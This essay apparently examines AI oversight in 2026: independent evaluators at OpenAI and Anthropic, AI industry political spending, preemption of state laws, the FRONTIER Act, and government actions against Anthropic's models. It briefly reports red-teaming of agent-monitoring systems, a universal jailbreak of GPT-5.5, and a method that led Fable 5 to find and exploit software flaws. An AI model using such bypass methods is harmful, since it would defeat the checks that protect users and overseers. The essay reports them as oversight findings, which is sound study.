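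thezvi makes a more basic complaint, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Anthropic had given precisely that as a reason for embedding evaluators, who could verify that a company "is keeping its safety commitments", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's promise, and "nobody had a good answer".

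OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people it has not approved. It also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under a White House accord it signed in September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on the task. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining.

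thezvi's verdict seems right, that the agreements are valuable and do not meet the pledge. The follow-up work will show whether OpenAI meant them as a first step. If Transluce gets the broader access that both sides say they intend for 2027, and METR gets the wider study it asked for, the narrow start will look like caution.

### Reading a report without its evidence

METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November, after its researchers had spent about 11 weeks with data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and had interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that using AI in research accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most useful. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto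 freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The argument is sound as far as it goes, since a report that helped rivals speed up would worsen the danger METR was measuring. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's lead just before it sold shares to the public, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered.

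The remaining numbers are still informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores has run at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range is wider, from 1.3 to 3, which means a year of work at Anthropic would yield between 16 months and three years of progress at the old pace. Even the bottom of that range is an acceleration, so it is more certain that progress has sped up than by how much.

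Outsiders could not have established that AI progress had accelerated. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The scores of unreleased models undermine that argument. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If the unreleased scores changed the minds of people who knew the subject, they were probably strong evidence.

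Readers should also ask which way an evaluator is likely to lean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 50% chance of having a serious problem. An independent evaluator reports a problem 80% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. For an evaluator worried about losing its access, those rates are only 20% and 1%.

| Evaluator | Chance of a real problem after a warning | Chance of a real problem after an all-clear |
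|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94% | 17% |
| Anxious to keep its access | 95% | 45% |

The anxious evaluator warns only when the evidence is overwhelming, so its warnings are as informative as the independent evaluator's. Its all-clear provides almost no information, since it lowers the chance of a problem only from 50% to 45%. METR's admission that it left out some unflattering claims is therefore a better reason to doubt its reassurances than to doubt its criticisms.

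This reasoning fails if the evaluator leans towards alarm. David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of fearmongering, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Rapid progress may also appeal to investors in a company about to list its shares, so the doubling is not clearly a finding against Anthropic's interests. A second METR report published that day, which required access to both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, is harder to dismiss. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

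The forecast deserves the least trust. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it said it was not confident and its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the forecast, so readers can't tell which considerations METR weighed.

An evaluator who has seen the redacted material can also judge whether it should have been removed. METR read the unredacted text of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, then assessed the redactions on their scope, justification, balance and materiality (METR, 2026). In auditing, an omission is material if it could change a reader's decision. Readers can rely on such an assessment without seeing the redacted material, but only if they trust METR.

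### Who pays the examiner

METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It accepts free use of companies' models, and at OpenAI it used about $400,000 worth in six days to analyse the company's own records. That is under 1% of the sum it had raised, so METR could manage without the free use, but it can't do this work unless a company invites it.

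Anthropic's first embedded evaluator works on different terms. In September Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on its findings. The letter later passed 200 signatures.

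Accenture fails the test on other business. According to its own announcement, it had already formed a joint group with Anthropic to sell Claude models to large organisations, and about 30,000 of its staff were to be trained on them. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, it would damage a product that its parent company sells.

Anthropic responds that Accenture knows how businesses use AI, that other evaluators will work alongside it, and that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources". With the last answer, Anthropic concedes that who pays an evaluator affects its independence. Having several evaluators helps only if they examine the same things. If Faculty alone tests a safeguard, METR's independence doesn't make that test more credible. Faculty is better understood as a contractor that helps Anthropic find faults. That work is useful, but outsiders shouldn't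 count Faculty's approval as an independent opinion.

Goodfire's position at OpenAI is similar. thezvi thinks its work there looks a lot like contracting, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour. But an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that may want to buy it.

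### Six people and a whole company

Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team with an employee's access also has to deal with all the documents an employee could read, and will spend most of its time keeping up. Based on a July staff count, Anthropic has about 930 employees for each of METR's six researchers. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week" and hoped it would become standard.

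A small team's chance of finding a problem depends on how widespread the problem is. Suppose the evaluators can read 5% of a company's records, chosen at random. If 20 records reveal a problem, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). If only one record reveals it, the chance is 5%. A small team can therefore detect a common bad practice, but it will probably miss a single concealed decision unless somebody tells it where to look. This makes private conversations with staff much more valuable to a small team than to a large one.

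A small team can also do well if it chooses a narrow target. In early 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee also found new weaknesses.

Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has said the nonprofit struggles to hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. People who understand the most advanced models have often learned about them at the companies that make them, so evaluators who refuse to hire anyone with that history would have few people to choose from. Evaluators can still disclose these ties and keep former employees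 away from assessments of their old employer.

### Credit without constraint

An evaluation can also make a company look careful without making it change anything. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.5's hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

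The institute's work was still useful, because it found a serious weakness and OpenAI says it acted on the finding. Such an evaluation is misleading only when people take it as approval of the product on sale. A developer could prevent this by stating which version the evaluators tested and whether they had checked the repairs.

The best evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep its access comes from METR's dealings with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence (METR, 2026). Three months later Anthropic opened its internal data to METR, and in October it gave six METR researchers access much like that of its own staff. The criticism may have embarrassed Anthropic, but there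 is no public sign that it delayed a model.

METR itself cannot delay a model, but it can inform lawmakers. In September its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face attack and how to anticipate the next incident like it.

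## How far can AI money bend lawmakers?

METR can tell senators what went wrong at OpenAI, but only lawmakers can turn its findings into an order that a developer must obey. Lawmakers also have to win elections. Groups funded by AI founders, investors and employees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

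### How a threat to spend works

American law limits a person's donations to a candidate for Congress to $3,500 per election in 2025 and 2026, and bars companies from giving candidates money directly. A super PAC (a kind of political action committee) gets around both limits by raising unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spending them to urge voters to elect or defeat someone. It can do this as long as it gives nothing to candidates and doesn't coordinate its advertising with them. It must name its donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret.

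AI investors copied their strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million helping to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic. Its advertisements focused on the issues voters cared about, which rarely included crypto. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter AI rules, told Bloomberg that members of both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model" (Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*).

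Fear lets a super PAC influence more lawmakers than it can afford to attack. Suppose it has $100 million and needs $10 million to put one member's seat in danger. It can attack only ten members, but anyone thinking of leading on an AI bill can expect to be among them. If a hundred members decide not to take the risk, the group has influenced all of them without spending anything. Public records don't show the bills that members decided not to write, so spending totals miss the threats that worked. Heavy spending may even be a sign that some members weren't deterred.

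A threat of this kind works only if members fear the advertisements more than they fear their voters.

### Two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and supports light regulation under a single national standard. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The results below come from a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit, which counted two of Leading the Future's races as still undecided.

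| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | One national standard that overrides state laws | Stricter safeguards, and state laws kept unless a strong federal law replaces them |
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at $25 million each | Anthropic, with $40 million to its nonprofit arm; Anthropic's chief executive and staff |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
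| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Anthropic's $40 million was about half of the $80 million that Scripps News says the nonprofit Public First Action had raised. But Anthropic (2026) says its gifts pay only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The election money traceable to the company came from individuals. Dario Amodei gave the super PAC $1 million, and several employees gave $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

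The restriction matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Federal law also lets a tax-exempt group like this one run advertisements on a political issue, as long as the ads don't tell people how to vote (Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*). Anthropic therefore faces the same question as OpenAI's president and investors about whether it is paying for rules that suit its business.

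The rival networks' aims overlap. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), both accept some safeguards, and Carson called preemption, a federal override of state laws, natural if Washington can agree on a comprehensive approach. They disagree mainly about how much a federal law must contain before it replaces state laws.

Neither network was among the biggest spenders. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the same elections, and Fairshake spent $166 million. Anthropic's $40 million was about 0.03% of the cash and short-term investments it held in June 2026. AI companies and their investors could afford to spend ten times as much in 2028, so the midterms show only how lawmakers responded to a fairly small sum.

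### The defeat of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, helped write the RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for the most capable AI models. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Its advertisements attacked his past work for Palantir, a software company that contracts with the immigration agency, and said little about AI. Yet a Palantir co-founder is among the group's donors. Bores replied that he had left Palantir over its contract with the agency.

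Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, nearly twice as much as the opposing side spent. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, by 39% to 35% (UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*).

Leading the Future can claim that its $8 million took four points from Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, told Axios that the attacks instead made Bores famous, and that he had been polling in single digits before them. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also notes that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted to pause the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, so the district still elected a supporter of AI regulation. Nobody can say which account is right, because two large campaigns were pulling in opposite directions and the race can't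 be rerun without them.

Leading the Future did lose support because of the attack. Strong protests from OpenAI's staff helped persuade Brockman to drop plans to give a second $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again, and Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Before signing the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future then supported the weaker version while campaigning against Bores, who had wanted the stronger one. Nobody has shown that the group caused the changes. But changing a bill's wording can help a company more than defeating one candidate, and it attracts far less attention.

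### What win rates can and can't show

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but the difference is weak evidence of influence, because a group that backs only candidates who are certain to win can have a perfect record without changing any result. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, compared federal spending records with independent ratings of each race and found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general elections.

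In the industry's largest bet on a competitive general election, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Candidates who win may also disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

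*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the results, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to work against the donors. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman later combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, and their best estimate of its average effect on voters' choices in general elections was zero. They did find effects in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. The AI groups spent about 74% of their money on primaries, where this research suggests it had the best chance of working.

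Money buys access to lawmakers. In a 2016 experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told some of them, chosen at random, that the visitors were campaign donors. Members and senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend when their office had been told this. Access is most useful for stopping legislation, since a bill must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. A donor who persuades a few senators to hold out can block a bill that most of Congress supports.

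Funding incumbents in safe seats therefore makes sense. An incumbent who will be in office for twenty years may be a better investment than a candidate in a close race, even if the money doesn't win any votes in the election. To detect this kind of influence, researchers would have to follow the members both networks backed, compare their amendments and votes on AI with those of similar members who got nothing, and check what each had said before the money arrived. That work can't begin until the new Congress votes.

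### What voters wanted

Public opinion moved against the industry. Hendrix (2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, and 32% did not. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

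On the same day, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said that members of Congress would fear going against voters more than they feared pro-AI spending. If he is right, the threat of that spending is much weaker for now. Several lawmakers who wrote state AI laws also did well, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

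But AI probably didn't decide the election. CBS News (2026) found that it was mainly a judgement on President Trump, driven by the cost of living. One exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but people can name several major factors. Survey researchers report in TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party and ideology. They surveyed 1,000 people at a single point in time, so they can't tell whether dislike of data centres won votes or people who already disliked the Republicans adopted the issue.

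Opposition to data centres also differs from concern about dangerous models. When the same researchers asked people to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its makers. A lawmaker could satisfy most of these voters by making data centres pay for their own electricity and water, without changing how models are tested.

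### Removing the states

The other way to deal with an unwelcome law is to take away lawmakers' power to pass it, as the US Congress can do to the states through preemption. AI companies have a legitimate case for preemption. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, points to states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He argues that such conflicts hurt small companies most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

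But the states also give a safety rule more chances to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that five states are each considering a law that makes developers publish their safety tests, and that each independently has a 30% chance of passing it. The chance that at least one does is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). One state's law is enough to inform the whole country, since anyone can read what a developer publishes for California. If preemption left the decision to Congress alone, and Congress were as likely to pass the law as any one state, the chance would fall to 30%. Letting each state decide also makes it more likely that one will pass a foolish law, which is the industry's complaint.

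Congress first considered preempting state AI laws without any federal rules to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

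An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make one harder to keep. Colorado's 2024 AI Act faced lawsuits from Musk's company xAI and from the Justice Department. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with one based on notices to consumers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". As with a super PAC, the threat alone may have swayed Colorado's legislators, though they could also have had their own doubts about the original law.

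The states have not all given way.

| State law | What it asks of companies | Pressure against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | The federal bills described below | Passed in 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar rules for the most capable models | Governor sought weaker reporting duties and penalties | Signed in weaker form |
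| Colorado, AI Act | Safety and testing duties | Lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department | Replaced in May 2026 |
| Utah, HB 286 | Safety plans and incident reports within 15 days | White House letter calling it "unfixable" | Died in the state Senate |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Broad rules on AI | Trade group asked the governor for a veto | Signed in 2026 |

The Utah bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in his party's primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House stopped the bill for a year, but its opposition didn't keep Fiefia from winning, and he plans to introduce the bill again.

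California's attempts to require audits of AI developers show how much a rule can weaken without being preempted. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy industry opposition. Early drafts of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the enacted law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. The weaker rule suits the industry, but it is also consistent with officials' concern that there were too few qualified auditors. A developer can comply by disclosing an arrangement no stronger than the weakest that OpenAI or Anthropic has offered its evaluators.

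### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws governing how companies build AI models. The draft went beyond safety laws and, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, would also have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court".

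The two split the draft into smaller bills. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, the bill on the most dangerous models, with two more sponsors from each party. It covers any developer that has used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and it places heavier duties on larger developers.

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any covered developer | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
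| Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI in three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework; pass through an independent audit every year; report risks from models used only inside the company |
| Very large: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI in three years | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety practices continuously |

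The verifiers would have powers that today's evaluators have to negotiate for. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) would give them access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and a new Commerce Department official at the same time. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could then suspend the model.

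The bill also gives verifiers a reason to report problems. A verifier loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. In the terms of Laffont and Tirole's model, this raises the cost of silence, especially for a verifier with several clients, which would lose all of them by covering up for one.

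King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising federal proposal so far, because licensed verifiers can update their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute. Its weak points are in the details:

- Developers would choose and hire their own verifiers, and could look for the most lenient one that the department had licensed.
- A model would pass if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A developer that predicted enormous benefits could justify a correspondingly large risk.
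- The department could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with fewer calculations, only Congress could bring that company in.
- Officials appointed by the president would license the verifiers, so the system would be only as independent as the department.

The fines are much larger than California's, at up to $1 million per violation per day. But the original bill would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said this was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still enforce general laws and rules that protect children, and their attorneys general could sue under the federal act. But if Congress passed the bill and the Commerce Department then neglected it, no state could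 compensate by writing a stronger law in those areas.

After the election, the bill shifted in the states' favour. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a version with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She has not released the full text, so it isn't clear who would decide whether a state law was stronger. That decision could matter as much as the rules themselves, because a developer could ask a court to strike down a state law as different but not stronger.

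The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, where they will need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him.

The order of events counts against the idea that AI industry donations shaped this bill. Leading the Future wanted a national rulebook, yet the bill's strongest protection for the industry was weakened within weeks of an election in which the group had outspent nearly every other single-issue campaign. A change in who held power explains the new version better than donations do. But the industry doesn't need to win the argument over a floor if it can keep Congress deadlocked. While the executive order remains in place, a deadlock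 leaves states to defend their laws one lawsuit at a time.

### Europe's second thoughts

Since the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, companies there have argued about how and when it should apply. The act sets general duties for the makers of general-purpose models and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts chosen by the European Commission drafted the code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

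Developers also had separate meetings with the code's drafters, which the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained gave them privileged access. During the process, the drafters moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that makers of the most powerful models must assess to a list they need only consider. Developers clearly influenced the code, but they didn't get everything they wanted. The final version still expects makers of the most powerful models to bring in independent outside evaluators in most cases, and Meta refused to sign it.

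In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the main obligations of the EU AI Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to as late as August 2028.

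Lobbying is one explanation, and the American government, which had threatened tariffs over Europe's digital rules, was also applying pressure. But the Commission had a practical reason too, because the bodies writing the technical standards that companies would use to comply had missed their deadline. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had also called for a pause, and his 2024 report had blamed heavy regulation for some of Europe's economic weakness. Officials could have come to agree with him without any company lobbying them.

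Stigler's test for oil quotas helps here. If the aim was to wait for the standards, a delay tied to them would have been enough. The Commission did propose such a delay, with a final deadline, and that part looks like a sincere response to a real problem. But the same package would also have ended companies' duty to register systems in sensitive areas that they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. Late standards don't explain that change, which would have made it harder for outsiders to find out which companies had exempted themselves. Lobbying, or a general wish to cut red tape, explains it better.

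The proposal left the main duties for general-purpose models in place, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026 as planned. Europe postponed protection against biased hiring software and unsafe products but kept most of the rules that apply to the most dangerous models.

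## Can a government turn oversight to its own ends?

Every proposal to strengthen oversight gives somebody in government more power. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, the US commerce secretary could suspend a dangerous model. The same power would let an official punish critics, reward friends, or make approval conditional on help with surveillance or war.

Officials can most easily turn oversight to their own ends when no written rule defines what makes a model too dangerous, because nobody can then show that they broke one. Secrecy also helps them, because outsiders can't check a decision against the rule and the evidence without seeing all three. An official whom the president can dismiss at will has a reason to guess what the president wants, so oversight can be misused without anyone giving an improper order.

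An honest government decision and a vindictive one can look the same from outside. In 2026 the US government took several actions on AI that observers interpreted in opposite ways. In each case, documents it has not released would do much to show which interpretation is right.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US military but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance inside the United States or for killing by fully automated weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes", according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), a law firm's summary. In March it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually keeps for foreign adversaries, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out. Several lawsuits followed. By May, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, OpenAI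 and others had signed agreements to supply the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected leaders answer to voters for how the country fights, while a company's chief executive doesn't. A commander also can't plan around software whose supplier may object halfway through an operation. But the Pentagon could have met that concern by ending the contract, since rival suppliers were ready to step in. The label went further, because it discourages other military contractors from working with Anthropic. By the test Stigler applied to oil quotas, the extra step looks like punishment. The military had also used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), so it evidently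 trusted the product in combat.

The Pentagon could answer this by releasing the risk assessment behind the label. An assessment that predates the quarrel and describes a flaw in Claude would support the official account. The rival companies' contracts would be just as informative, because if any of them contains the limits Anthropic wanted, those limits can't have been the risk.

### Early access for the government

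In April Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs several departments to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on electronic communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose.

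There are good security reasons for most of this. If a model can find flaws faster than people can repair them, hospitals and banks need a head start on criminals, and publishing the tests would show attackers where to look.

Because the tests are classified, a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered, according to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Early access is also valuable, so companies have a reason to please the officials who grant it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that later administrations will inherit any such choke point and use it as a political tool. The NSA has its own interest in early access, because it breaks into foreign computer systems and could get the best hacking tools a month before most defenders.

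The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, and Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thinks it was treated unfairly can't sue under it. Without revealing any test, the government could dispel much of the suspicion by publishing a list of covered models and trusted partners, with the date of each decision and a one-sentence explanation.

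### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter imposing export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

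Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed this on to the administration. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others can easily check it, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter.

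A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible motive, a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models, staff to work with government testers, a large amount of computing power, and advance copies of its reports on misuse.

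Safety concerns explain why officials acted so fast and why they relented once Anthropic had a fix. They don't explain as well why the letter singled out foreigners, when an American criminal could have used the same trick. The most likely reason is that export law was the fastest tool available. Reddie (2026) shows in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that this law fits the case badly, because the model never leaves the country and it isn't clear what the company is exporting.

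Safety doesn't explain why weaker models that could do the same things stayed on sale. That looks suspicious because the government was already fighting Anthropic in court, but officials may simply have overreacted to the alarming phone call they had just had about the world's most powerful public model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the government was acting for safety or trying to crush a company it disliked.

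The Commerce Department has never published its letter. It could release the letter, Amazon's report and any tests its own experts ran on other models. The safety explanation would be much weaker if those experts knew on 12 June that Kimi K2.7 could do what Fable 5 did, while Anthropic's account would be much weaker if they had found something worse.

Whatever its motive, the government showed that it can enforce a decision against a leading developer within hours. No board, evaluator or group of employees is publicly known to have taken a leading developer's model off the market against the developer's wishes.

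### A request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
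|---|---|---|
| Method | Export controls | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before broad release |
| Who had access at first | Nobody | A small group known to the government |
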